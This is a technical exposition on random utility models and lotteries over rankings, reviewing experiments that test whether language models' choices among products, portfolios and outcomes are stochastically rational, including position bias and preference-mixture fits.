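We can recover a single lottery from the choices only with favourable data or further assumptions. We can test Turansick's condition from the data alone by checking whether any paths with positive flow branch. If we already have a lottery that fits the data, we can check its rankings instead. The lottery is unique if no two of its rankings have the same top k alternatives but order both those k and the rest differently.

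The cyclic lottery over abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc passes this check, because no two of its rankings share the same top one, two or three alternatives. Each ranking has a different favourite, so its weight is how often that favourite is chosen from the full menu. However, with four or more alternatives, every lottery that gives all rankings positive weight fails the check, including those behind the softmax rule.

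Other approaches restrict the rankings in advance. If the alternatives have a natural order, we can assume *single-crossing* preferences, which Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu introduced for this purpose in 2017. Suppose a canteen sells small, medium and large portions. The customers' preferences are single-crossing if we can arrange the customers in one line so that, for any two sizes, everyone who prefers the smaller one stands before everyone who prefers the larger one.

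Now suppose that medium beats small with frequency 0.8, large beats small with frequency 0.5, and large beats medium with frequency 0.3. The first 20% of the line must prefer small to medium, the first 50% must prefer small to large, and the first 70% must prefer medium to large. These three cut-off points determine every customer's ranking:

| Part of the line | Ranking |
|---|---|
| First 20% | small, medium, large |
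| Next 30% | medium, small, large |
| Next 20% | medium, large, small |
| Last 30% | large, medium, small |

Single-crossing therefore lets us recover the lottery from choices between pairs alone, but it allows few rankings. Each change of ranking along the line reverses at least one pair, and no pair can reverse twice, so n alternatives allow at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 46 for ten alternatives. Many choice frequencies that a lottery over rankings can produce cannot come from a single-crossing lottery.

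### Expected utility over gambles

When the alternatives are gambles, we can assume every draw is an expected-utility function. Gul and Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices from menus of gambles then determine the distribution of utility functions. Lin's *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives a short proof for gambles with money prizes.

Suppose the prizes are $0, $10 and $20, with utilities of 0, u and 1. Whenever u exceeds t, the chooser takes a certain $10 over a gamble that pays $20 with probability t and nothing otherwise. By varying t, we can find the whole distribution of u.

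A fourth prize adds another unknown utility, v, and we also need to know how u and v vary together. Lin's proof compares a fixed gamble with slightly different ones, shifting small amounts of probability among the prizes. These comparisons show how often any weighted sum of u and v falls below any given number. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all these weighted sums determine the joint distribution of u and v. For example, the variance of u + v equals the sum of their separate variances plus twice their covariance, so we can calculate the covariance from the three variances. Fishburn's example lacks this information because its menus contain no gambles over a, b, c and d.

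The assumption can restore uniqueness even with four gambles. Caradonna and Turansick use the following:

| Gamble | Lower prize | Higher prize | Probability of the higher prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | $20 | 1/2 |
| b | $5 | $25 | 1/2 |
| c | $10 | $20 | 3/4 |
| d | $5 | $25 | 3/4 |

Anyone who prefers more money ranks c above a and d above b. Under expected utility, anyone who ranks b above a must also rank d above c, because c is an even chance of a or $20 and d is an even chance of b or $25. Only five rankings remain: dcba, dcab, dbca, cdab and cadb. At most one lottery over these five can fit any given set of choice frequencies.

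Without the expected-utility assumption, different lotteries can again produce the same choice frequencies. For example, half dcba and half cdab gives the same frequencies as half dcab and half cdba. Expected utility forbids the ranking cdba because it places b above a but c above d. The lottery's uniqueness therefore depends on an assumption that many people violate in experiments.

Lin examines how far the assumption can be relaxed. Uniqueness still holds for disappointment aversion, a theory that adds one parameter to expected utility for how people weigh outcomes worse or better than the gamble's overall value. It fails for the broader class of betweenness preferences, in which a mixture of two gambles always ranks between them. Under weighted expected utility, it holds with three prizes but fails with four or more. *Random Non-Expected Utility (2020)* notes that observing joint choices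 across several menus would improve identification.

### Selecting one lottery

We can also allow every ranking and use a rule to select one of the lotteries that fit. In 2024, the economist Elchin Suleymanov proposed *branching independence*, which requires that once we know which alternatives fill the top k places, their order is independent of the order of the rest. If a lottery over rankings can produce a table of choice frequencies, exactly one lottery with this property produces it. Falmagne's construction gives this lottery because it draws the alternative for each place without regard to the order of those above it.

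Caradonna and Turansick propose another rule, called *swap progressivity*, which needs an order on the alternatives. A lottery satisfies it if its rankings can be lined up so that, whenever two rankings share their top k alternatives, the later ranking's next alternative is the same as the earlier one's or comes before it in the given order. Every admissible table again has exactly one such lottery. If a single-crossing lottery fits the table, this rule selects it.

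The transport voters show how much the choice of rule matters. The following three lotteries all have the same choice frequencies on every menu:

| Rule | abcd | badc | abdc | bacd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap progressivity, order a, b, d, c | 0 | 0 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Swap progressivity, order a, b, c, d | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Branching independence | 15/64 | 15/64 | 25/64 | 9/64 |

The lottery has two, three or four components, depending on the rule. Caradonna and Turansick order the policies by cost, from a (the most expensive) to c (the cheapest), which gives the lottery with two components. Swapping the positions of c and d in that order gives three components and the lowest possible share of suburban commuters instead of the highest. The voters are the same in each case, so choosing a single lottery needs a justification from outside the polls.

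### How many rankings can a model allow?

Any approach that restricts the rankings in advance must rule out most of them when there are many alternatives. Chambers and Turansick, in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, call a list of allowed rankings *identified* if no two lotteries over it produce the same choice frequencies. They prove that an identified list for n alternatives has at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings, and that for every n some identified list reaches this limit.

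| Alternatives | All rankings | Most in an identified list |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 18 |
| 5 | 120 | 50 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 4,098 |

We can find the limit by counting free numbers. The frequencies on a menu add up to one, so a menu with m alternatives has m − 1 free frequencies. All the menus that can be formed from n alternatives have (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 in total. The weights in a lottery also add up to one, so a list of k rankings has k − 1 free weights. If there are more free weights than free frequencies, we can change some weights without changing any frequency.

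A list of rankings can stay below the limit and still not have unique weights, as the four rankings in Fishburn's example show. Chambers and Turansick give a sufficient condition for uniqueness called *edge decomposability*, which requires every group of rankings from the list to include one whose path uses an arc that no other path in the group uses. We can then recover the weights one by one. The flow on such an arc equals the weight of its ranking, so we subtract it from every arc on that ranking's path and repeat with the remaining rankings.

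The limit assumes data on every menu. With data only on pairs, there are n(n − 1)/2 free frequencies, so the same counting argument limits an identified list to n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings. This is also the maximum number of rankings in a single-crossing set. If an experiment offers every pair from ten alternatives, an identified list can have at most 46 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings.

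## Do language models' answers fit any lottery over rankings?

Chang and colleagues asked two language models to choose watches from thousands of different menus and found that no lottery over rankings fits either model's answers. To interpret this result, we need to know where a language model's choice frequencies come from and how far they are from the nearest lottery.

### From scores to choice frequencies

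An experimenter puts the menu in the prompt and asks for one option. A typical prompt in Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, describes two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, and ends with "I choose Option". The network scores every *token*, a word or piece of a word, that could come next, and the softmax rule gives a token i with score u(i) the probability

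exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens and τ is a positive number called the *temperature*.

A lower temperature makes differences in score matter more. If the running example's frequencies come from temperature 1, then at temperature 0.5 the softmax weights of 3, 2 and 1 become 9, 4 and 1, so a's frequency on the full menu rises from 50% to 64%. Near temperature zero the model almost always picks a, and at very high temperatures it picks each of the three options about equally often.

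An experimenter has to convert token probabilities into choice frequencies. A label can correspond to several tokens, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so Buchanan and Foster add up their probabilities. Some probability goes to tokens that name no option, and the experimenter has to leave these out. The probabilities also depend on the order of the options, so p(x, D) has to be an average over different orders. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the answer's probabilities depend on that reasoning too, and the choice frequency is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. An experimenter who cannot see the token probabilities has to estimate the choice frequencies by asking the same question many times and counting the answers.

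### Why the softmax step does not guarantee a lottery

Within one prompt, the softmax step is a random utility model with double exponential noise multiplied by τ. But each menu is a new prompt with new scores, so Buchanan and Foster treat consistency across prompts as something to test.

A model whose utilities can change with the menu can produce any table of positive choice frequencies. For softmax with unrestricted scores, we set the score of x on menu D to τ ln p(x, D).

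Suppose a model gives a higher score to the middle-priced of three watches, which cost $299, $329 and $399. When it is offered only two of them, it scores both 0 and picks each half the time. When it is offered all three, it scores the $329 watch 1 and the others 0. At temperature 1, it then picks the $329 watch 58% of the time, up from 50% in the pairs. This increase violates regularity, so no lottery over rankings fits the model's choices.

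At temperature 2, the same scores do fit a lottery. On the full menu, the $329 watch has a frequency of 0.45 and the others have 0.27 each. All three are below their pair frequencies of 0.5, so regularity holds, and with three alternatives regularity guarantees that a lottery fits.

If the scores are finite, the frequencies always fit some lottery at a high enough temperature. As the temperature rises, the model's choices approach uniform. Uniform choice is a softmax rule with equal weights, so all its Block–Marschak polynomials are positive, and they stay positive if the frequencies change slightly. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model takes the highest-scoring option on every menu, and a lottery fits in the limit only if a single ranking puts the chosen option first on every menu. A test of the lottery model therefore applies to a language model at a particular temperature.

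### Eighteen watches

Chang and colleagues used 18 Apple Watches that differed in features such as size, colour and price. These watches can form 262,125 menus of two or more. The experiment included all 153 pairs, all 816 menus of three, and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size, or 8,807 menus in total.

Chang and colleagues chose GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash because the models were relatively advanced but cheap to run. In the prompt, the model was buying one watch for itself with its own money, and it had to reply with only the number of its choice. One menu offered a 46mm Series 11 in black for $329 and a 42mm Series 11 in rose gold for $299. Each model received every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time, and gave about 17.6 million answers in total.

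The projection test rejected both models with a p-value of 0.000, meaning that fewer than five of the 10,000 bootstrap samples supported a lottery.

| | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest lottery | 13.390 | 7.221 |
| 95% interval | 11.942–14.836 | 5.453–8.988 |
| Distance per menu | 0.143 | 0.077 |

### How large is the departure?

The distance is the square root of a sum over all 8,807 menus, so it grows with the number of menus. The last row of the table shows the distance on a typical menu (the root mean square), which is the full distance divided by √8,807, or about 94.

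On a menu of two watches, a distance of 0.143 means that one watch is chosen 10 percentage points more often than the lottery predicts and the other 10 points less often. On a menu of eight, about the average size in this experiment, it means that between 10% and 20% of the answers would have to change to match the lottery, depending on how many watches share the discrepancy. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the corresponding range is 5% to 11%.

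These departures are much larger than the sampling error. With 2,000 answers, the estimated frequency of a watch that the model picks half the time has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If the model picks a watch with probability p, the estimated frequency has variance p(1 − p)/2,000. Adding this up over a menu gives an expected squared error of (1 − s)/2,000, where s is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also the probability that two answers to that menu name the same watch. Over 8,807 menus the total is at most 4.4, and its square root, the sampling error on the scale of the reported distances, is at most about 2.1.

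The 95% intervals are consistent with this calculation. Moving the observed frequencies by some amount changes their distance from the admissible set by at most that amount, so Chang and colleagues use the 95% limit of the bootstrap sampling error as the half-width of each interval. The half-widths are 1.45 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.77 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, both below 2.1. If the table's distances were squared, sampling errors of this size would make the intervals several times wider. The distance is about nine times the half-width for GPT-6 Luna and four times for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so neither interval comes near zero.

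The experiment was large enough to detect much smaller departures. A distance of 1.8 would have put zero outside either interval, and on a menu of two this corresponds to a discrepancy of only about 1.4 percentage points. With this many answers, rejection alone would be a poor guide to how badly the lottery model fits. The lower ends of the intervals are a better guide, since even they correspond to discrepancies of 9 and 4 points on a menu of two.

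The human data on choice overload show how much the test's result depends on the amount of data. The same test did not reject a lottery for these data, although the distance per menu was almost the same as for GPT-6 Luna, at 0.133 (2.299 over 301 menus). Sampling error could account for a distance of this size in the human study, so the two results don't show that people are closer to a lottery than GPT-6 Luna is.

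### Is DeepSeek V4 Flash more consistent?

Chang and colleagues use the distance to measure departure from *stochastic rationality*, their term for choices that some lottery over rankings could produce. DeepSeek V4 Flash departs less from it than GPT-6 Luna does. The two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, and each misses the true distance at most 5% of the time, so the difference is significant at the 10% level.

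However, a chooser can also get closer to a lottery by answering more randomly. Uniformly random choice comes from a lottery, so replacing half of a model's answers with uniformly random picks would reduce its distance by at least half. GPT-6 Luna's distance would then be at most 6.7, below DeepSeek V4 Flash's, although its preferences would be no more coherent.

The half-widths suggest that DeepSeek V4 Flash did answer more randomly. Putting them into the formula for the sampling error gives an average s of about 0.52 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.29 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where s is the chance that two answers to the same menu name the same watch. Some of the difference in distance may come from this extra randomness.

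The results cover one kind of product and two inexpensive models, each with one style of prompt. The distance also doesn't show which of the lottery model's conditions failed. The pairs might violate a triangle inequality, or a language model might choose a watch more often when a third is added to the menu. The experiment's data allow a direct check of regularity, because each of the 816 three-watch menus allows six comparisons with a pair, or 4,896 in total.

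### Could the order of the options explain it?

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list, but a model that chose only by position would have passed the test. Suppose it always picks the first watch. Because the order is random, each of the m watches on a menu comes first 1/m of the time, so the model picks each with frequency 1/m. A lottery that gives all rankings equal weight produces the same frequencies. Any other rule based only on position also leads to these frequencies, because each watch is equally likely to be in each position.

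Choices that mix position bias with preference can also fit a lottery over rankings. If the model picks the first option, say, 30% of the time, whatever the menu, and otherwise follows a lottery over rankings, its choices are a mixture of two lotteries, which is itself a lottery.

But position bias can cause a violation if the model adds a bonus to an option's score based on its position. Suppose a, b and c have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first option listed gets a bonus of 1.5, and the model always picks the option with the highest total.

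| Menu | First in the list | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | a 3.5, b 1 | a |
| {a, b} | b | a 2, b 2.5 | b |
| {a, b, c} | a | a 3.5, b 1, c 0 | a |
| {a, b, c} | b | a 2, b 2.5, c 0 | b |
| {a, b, c} | c | a 2, b 1, c 1.5 | a |

When the options are listed in random order, the model's probability of picking a rises from one half with {a, b} to two thirds with the full menu, which violates regularity. The bonus for being listed first is enough for b to beat a, but not enough for c to win. When c is listed first, b doesn't get the bonus, so a wins.

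Shuffling therefore rules out pure position bias as the explanation for the rejection, but not a position bonus combined with ordinary preferences. To separate the bonus from the preferences, an experimenter could compare menus with the order held fixed, or correct the scores for position before computing frequencies. Buchanan and Foster correct the scores.

### Portfolios and token probabilities

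Buchanan and Foster tested twelve language models on choices between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For the seven *open-weight* models, whose internal values anyone can inspect, they read the scores of the labels directly. For most tests of the five commercial models, they estimated choice probabilities from repeated answers. The temperature was always 1, and the models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first.

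Three of the tests bear on whether one set of utilities could explain the choices:

- *Completeness* is the probability that the model's answer is one of the labels on the menu.
- *Label consistency*, which Buchanan and Foster call reflexivity, uses menus in which A and B are the same portfolio. The index is twice the share of the less popular label, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the model always picks the same label.
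- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when a third, worse than both, joins the menu. If the odds change by a factor of k, the index is 2/(1 + k), with k always at least 1.

| Model | Completeness | Label consistency | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
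| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Most models almost always answered with a valid label, but few treated the two labels alike. The best result was an index of 0.836, which means a split of about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios. GPT-4o picked the same label more than 99% of the time. All the open-weight models except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

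Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic consequence, because the investor gets the same portfolio either way. This is true when the portfolios are identical, but their own statistical model treats the bias as a constant bonus in the score, which can also decide the choice between two portfolios that are close in value.

To remove the bonus, they present each pair in both orders and work with the *log-odds*, the difference between the two labels' scores. Suppose a's score is 1 higher than b's and the first position adds 1.5. The first option then leads by 2.5 when a comes first and by 0.5 when b does. Half the difference between these leads is 1, which is a's true advantage. Averaging the frequencies would not recover it. The model picks a with frequency 0.92 when a comes first and 0.38 when b does, which averages to 0.65. With no bonus, an advantage of 1 gives 0.73.

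After this correction, choices between pairs looked much like those of a single investor with some noise. All twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. For the seven open-weight models, a utility function with one parameter for risk aversion explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score gaps. The models' majority choices also rarely formed cycles. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the worst result, with 86% of its tested chains of preferences consistent.

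### Adding a third portfolio

But no model came close to a perfect score for independence when the menu included a third portfolio, even though the new portfolio had a lower return and more risk than both of the others. If every menu had Gemma 4's average index of 0.122, adding the third portfolio would change the odds of choosing one of the original two over the other by a factor of about 15. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the factor would be only 1.17.

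The index makes models with large score gaps look worse. An extra percentage point of expected return raises a portfolio's score by about 1.5 in Gemma 4, but by only 0.04 in Llama 3.1 (8B). Adding the third portfolio changed the odds by as much as a change in expected return of about 1.8 percentage points would in Gemma 4, and about 4.1 points in Llama 3.1 (8B). Llama 3.1 (8B) had the best index, but it was the more sensitive of the two to the added portfolio by this rough measure.

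If the answers violate independence, no single softmax rule fits both menus, but a lottery over rankings still might, as the earlier mixture of two softmax rules showed. To reject every lottery using these menus, we would have to show that the answers violate regularity, which depends on how often the model picks the third portfolio. The index omits that frequency because it uses only the odds between the first two portfolios.

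Suppose a and b start with even odds, and adding the third portfolio shifts the odds toward a by a factor of 15, as with Gemma 4. Then a gets 94% of the choices that go to either a or b. Regularity requires a's overall frequency to stay at or below 0.5, which happens only if the model picks the third portfolio at least 47% of the time. With the factor of 1.17 for Llama 3.1 (8B), 7% would be enough. If a model almost never picks the third portfolio, nearly any change in the odds violates regularity, because one of the first two portfolios gains almost all of what the other loses.

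This experiment also differs from the usual test for a decoy effect. The small bowl of soup in the canteen was clearly worse than the large bowl but not clearly worse than the pie, so it made only the large bowl look good. Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio is worse than both others, so it gives no obvious reason to favour either. The odds still changed. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this is related to position bias, because the models with the strongest label bias had some of the largest changes.

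Training can reduce this sensitivity. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen utility function, once with almost no risk aversion and once with more. An earlier version of the training, which focused on the score gaps between two portfolios, lowered the independence index from 0.920 to 0.355 and 0.587, respectively. They then penalized changes caused by position or by a worse third option, and adjusted some other settings. The index rose to 0.948 and 0.800, and label consistency rose to about 0.99 for both. So a model can learn the right utilities for pairs and still change its odds on larger menus, unless the training also covers those menus.

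The independence index of Qwen 3 (14B) also varied with the wording of the prompt. It was 0.32 with the main prompt, 0.45 when the same portfolios appeared in a compact list, and 0.48 with more neutral wording. A lottery that fits a model's answers to one prompt may therefore not fit its answers when the same menus are worded differently.

### Nudges and model updates

Other research on how language models shop does not test whether their choices fit a lottery over rankings. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) surveys ideas and reports no experiments of its own. It cites evidence that language models are more susceptible to nudges than people are. It also cites a study in which shopping agents concentrated their purchases on a few products and updates to the models shifted market shares substantially.

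A lottery over rankings can fit concentrated demand by putting most of its weight on rankings with the same favourite. It can also fit answers given under a nudge that appears on every menu, as long as the nudge changes the model's utilities in the same way each time. But if an experimenter uses the nudge on only some menus, the menus with it and the menus without it may need different lotteries.

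Updates create a similar problem when a test of a commercial model runs for several weeks. Suppose the old version answers the pairs and the new version answers the menus of three. If the new version tends to pick a certain watch more often, the watch's share of choices may be higher in the menus of three than in the pairs, which looks like a violation of regularity even if each version follows its own lottery. The experimenter can avoid this by using a fixed version of the model or by presenting the menus in random order throughout the test. With a random order, each menu gets about the same mixture of the two versions, so a lottery still fits if each version follows one.

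## Do several orderings predict a language model's choices better than one?

Researchers who measure a language model's preferences usually fit a single utility function to its choices between pairs of options. Chawla and colleagues fitted several at once and found that this often predicts the choices better. Both models are lotteries over rankings, so comparing them can show whether a particularly simple lottery is enough, but not whether any lottery fits.

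### One utility function for 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer and required them to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked most questions ten times at temperature 1, with the options in both orders, and averaged the answers. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected which pairs to ask about. It favoured pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

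They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x), independent of the others, so

p(x, {x, y}) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Thurstone's Case V has one spread for all the alternatives, but here each outcome has its own.

Mazeika and colleagues checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the more frequent choice in pairs left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. The probability that three outcomes form a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for choices made by coin flip. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

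However, this kind of accuracy cannot distinguish one ranking from several. Suppose a chooser uses the ranking abc 60% of the time and bca 40% of the time. The chooser then picks a over b 60% of the time, a over c 60% of the time, and b over c every time. The single ranking abc predicts the more frequent choice in all three pairs, so its accuracy is 100%.

With separate spreads, one utility function can imitate this lottery over two rankings if the value of one alternative is very uncertain. Suppose b has a mean of 3 and c has a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a has a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 100. Then a beats b with frequency 0.60 and c with frequency 0.61, and b almost always beats c.

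### What later studies found

Several later studies question what the fitted utilities measure. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries and found that GPT-4o valued all lives equally when it could give a neutral answer. Without that option, a hierarchy of countries appeared. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked for their preferences, and they did so 48.2% to 100% of the time.

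Mazeika and colleagues allow for indifference when a model answers "A" whichever option is listed first. They count this as an even split because they think models express indifference by always picking the same letter. As evidence, they show that averaging over both orders of the options makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a position bias unrelated to indifference, so the better fit doesn't show that the bias expresses indifference.

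*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues measured stated preferences, since the models compared descriptions of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such preferences affect what models do. It fitted the same type of utilities to 28 combinations of model and subject area, and each fit predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. The models then wrote entries for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. Promising an outcome with a high fitted utility did not reliably produce better entries than promising one with a low fitted utility.

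*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) follows Mazeika and colleagues in measuring coherence by predictive accuracy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, show that accurate prediction does not guarantee coherence. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions of each. They then compared all seven versions with 30 other statements, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should win against a given statement at least as often as a worse one.

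On average, only 59.5% of the series of seven win rates passed this test. Yet a regression on the same choices predicted held-out answers well. Given one trial in which the model chose the version and one in which it chose the other statement, the regression gave the version a higher probability in the first trial about 92% of the time. Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 passed in 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of cases. Reasoning raised these figures by 17 to 33 percentage points.

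A series fails the test if the win rate dips even slightly as the outcome improves. But a large dip would be evidence against every lottery over rankings. Under any such lottery, the triangle inequality means that improving an outcome can lower its win rate against another statement by no more than the rate at which the original beats the improved version directly. In Ajayi and colleagues' direct comparisons, the models chose the better version 97.3% of the time, so dips could average at most about 3 points. The pass rate counts the series with dips but doesn't measure how deep they are.

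### Testing for independent noise

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. Given two options, the models had to pick the US city with more people, the isotope with the longer half-life, the funnier joke, or the person a self-driving car should sacrifice. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected human answers to such dilemmas. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, in both orders, with four versions of the prompt. Two versions included a role, such as a professional comedian judging the jokes.

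Their test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which every independent-noise model satisfies. It has three steps:

1. Sort the items by their average win rate against all the others.
2. For every three items a, b and c in that order, calculate how far p(a, {a, c}) falls short of the larger of p(a, {a, b}) and p(b, {b, c}), and average these shortfalls, counting any that are negative as zero.
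3. Estimate how large the average would be through sampling error alone. To do this, fit a curve on which an item's win frequency never falls as its lead in average win rate grows, then simulate 1,000 data sets from the curve.

The curve approximates a model with independent noise of any shape, and it does so best when the items' scores are close together.

The observed shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly all combinations of model and task. To check whether the prompts or the order of the options were responsible, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The observed shortfalls still exceeded the simulated ones in all eight, but the size of the excess varied widely. The median excess was a negligible 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine.

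However, testing each order separately doesn't remove position bias. Suppose a, b and c have scores of 0, 1 and 2, the first option gets a bonus of 1.5, and the options always appear in alphabetical order. Then a leads b, b leads c, and c leads a, each by 0.5, so a single list of scores produces a cycle.

Averaging over both orders would remove this cycle, because the averaged frequency again depends only on the gap between the two scores. The pooled data average over both orders, but they also combine four prompts that may elicit different scores. A test that averages over both orders within each prompt would exclude both explanations.

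Even if neither explanation holds, the test rejects only models with independent and identically distributed noise, which is what Chawla and colleagues mean by "random utility". A lottery over rankings could therefore still fit the choices. Chawla and colleagues also include the model of Mazeika and colleagues in the rejected family, but that model gives each alternative its own spread, so it can violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the example with the uncertain alternative shows.

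That model cannot produce a cycle of majority choices, though, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more often. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

### A mixture of Bradley–Terry models

To explain the violations, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture with up to five components. Component k has a score θ(k, x) for each item x and a probability α(k) of flipping a coin, which represents answers where the language model says it is picking at random. If component k makes the choice, x beats y with frequency

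α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + e^(θ(k, y) − θ(k, x))).

For each comparison, chance draws component k with probability π(k). The overall frequency is the average of the components' frequencies, weighted by π(k).

Instead of fixing the number of components, Chawla and colleagues used a prior distribution that lets the weights of unneeded components shrink towards zero. They then calculated an *effective number* of components,

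exp(−Σ π(k) ln π(k)).

This is 2 for two equal weights and 1.38 for weights of 90% and 10%. The results for the seven models were:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64† | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49† | 4.86 |
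| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81† | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97† | 1.00 | 1.11 |

† The fitting algorithm did not converge well.

The highest values are close to the limit of five, so a fit that allowed more components might have found more. The effective number also depends only on the weights, so two equally weighted components count as two even if they rank all the items in the same order.

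The human answers to the Moral Machine gave three components, with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The largest favors sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. The second favors sparing doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4 31B's single component resembles the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but has no clear relation to the third. The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, because the fit doesn't use information about who gave each answer.

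### Where the components come from

A Bradley–Terry model is the softmax rule for pairs, and a coin flip is a softmax rule with equal weights. A lottery over rankings can produce softmax choices, so every mixture of Bradley–Terry models and coin flips is also a lottery over rankings. A good fit therefore doesn't test the lottery model. If a language model's true choice frequencies violate a triangle inequality, no such mixture can reproduce them, however many components it has.

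A single Bradley–Terry model is already a lottery over all 50! rankings of the items, so "several orderings" here means several lists of scores, each with its own noise.

The fit uses only counts of how often each item beat each other item, such as x beating y in 70 of 100 comparisons. It does not use information about which answers came together or which prompt produced them. Pair frequencies alone cannot determine a lottery over rankings of 50 items, so the components depend on the assumption that each one has the Bradley–Terry form. With five components, the model has 254 free parameters to fit 1,225 frequencies.

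The components also depend on the priors. One setting, γ, controls how readily the prior adds components. Before seeing the data, the expected number of components for m comparisons is about γ ln(1 + m/γ), ignoring the limit of five. One answer to each question in a task would give 9,800 comparisons, so the expected number would be about 1.1 with γ = 0.1 and 4.9 with γ = 0.5, the two values that Chawla and colleagues tried on simulated data.

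The data in those simulations came from mixtures with known components. The method usually recovered the components, but it did worse when there were five, especially when their scores were similar, and it failed when most answers were coin flips. The simulations show that the method can find components in data from such a mixture, but they cannot show that a language model's answers come from one.

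### Predicting held-out pairs

Chawla and colleagues tested predictions on pairs left out of the fitting, because a model with more free parameters always fits its own data at least as well as one with fewer. They divided the 1,225 pairs into five groups, hid one group at a time, fitted the mixture to the other four, and compared its predictions with the observed frequencies in the hidden group. They did the same with a single Bradley–Terry model, with and without coin flips.

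The mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as both single models in most cases. The gains were largest for the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

The lottery over abc and bca shows how a second component can help. Option a beats b as often as it beats c, so a single list of scores has to give b and c equal scores, even though b always beats c. Two lists, one for each ranking, avoid this contradiction.

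The gains are good evidence that one list of scores with the same noise for every item is too simple. They are weaker evidence for separate components, because the mixture was tested only against that simple model. A single utility function with a separate spread for each item, as in *Utility Engineering*, might have predicted the hidden pairs just as well.

Correlated noise is another rival explanation, which Chawla and colleagues list among the limits of their study. Suppose a model's scores for children and pregnant women rise and fall together. Thurstone's original equation already included such a correlation. If the scores take only two sets of values, this is a mixture with two components. If they vary continuously, there are no separate components, but a mixture with a few components may still approximate the choice frequencies.

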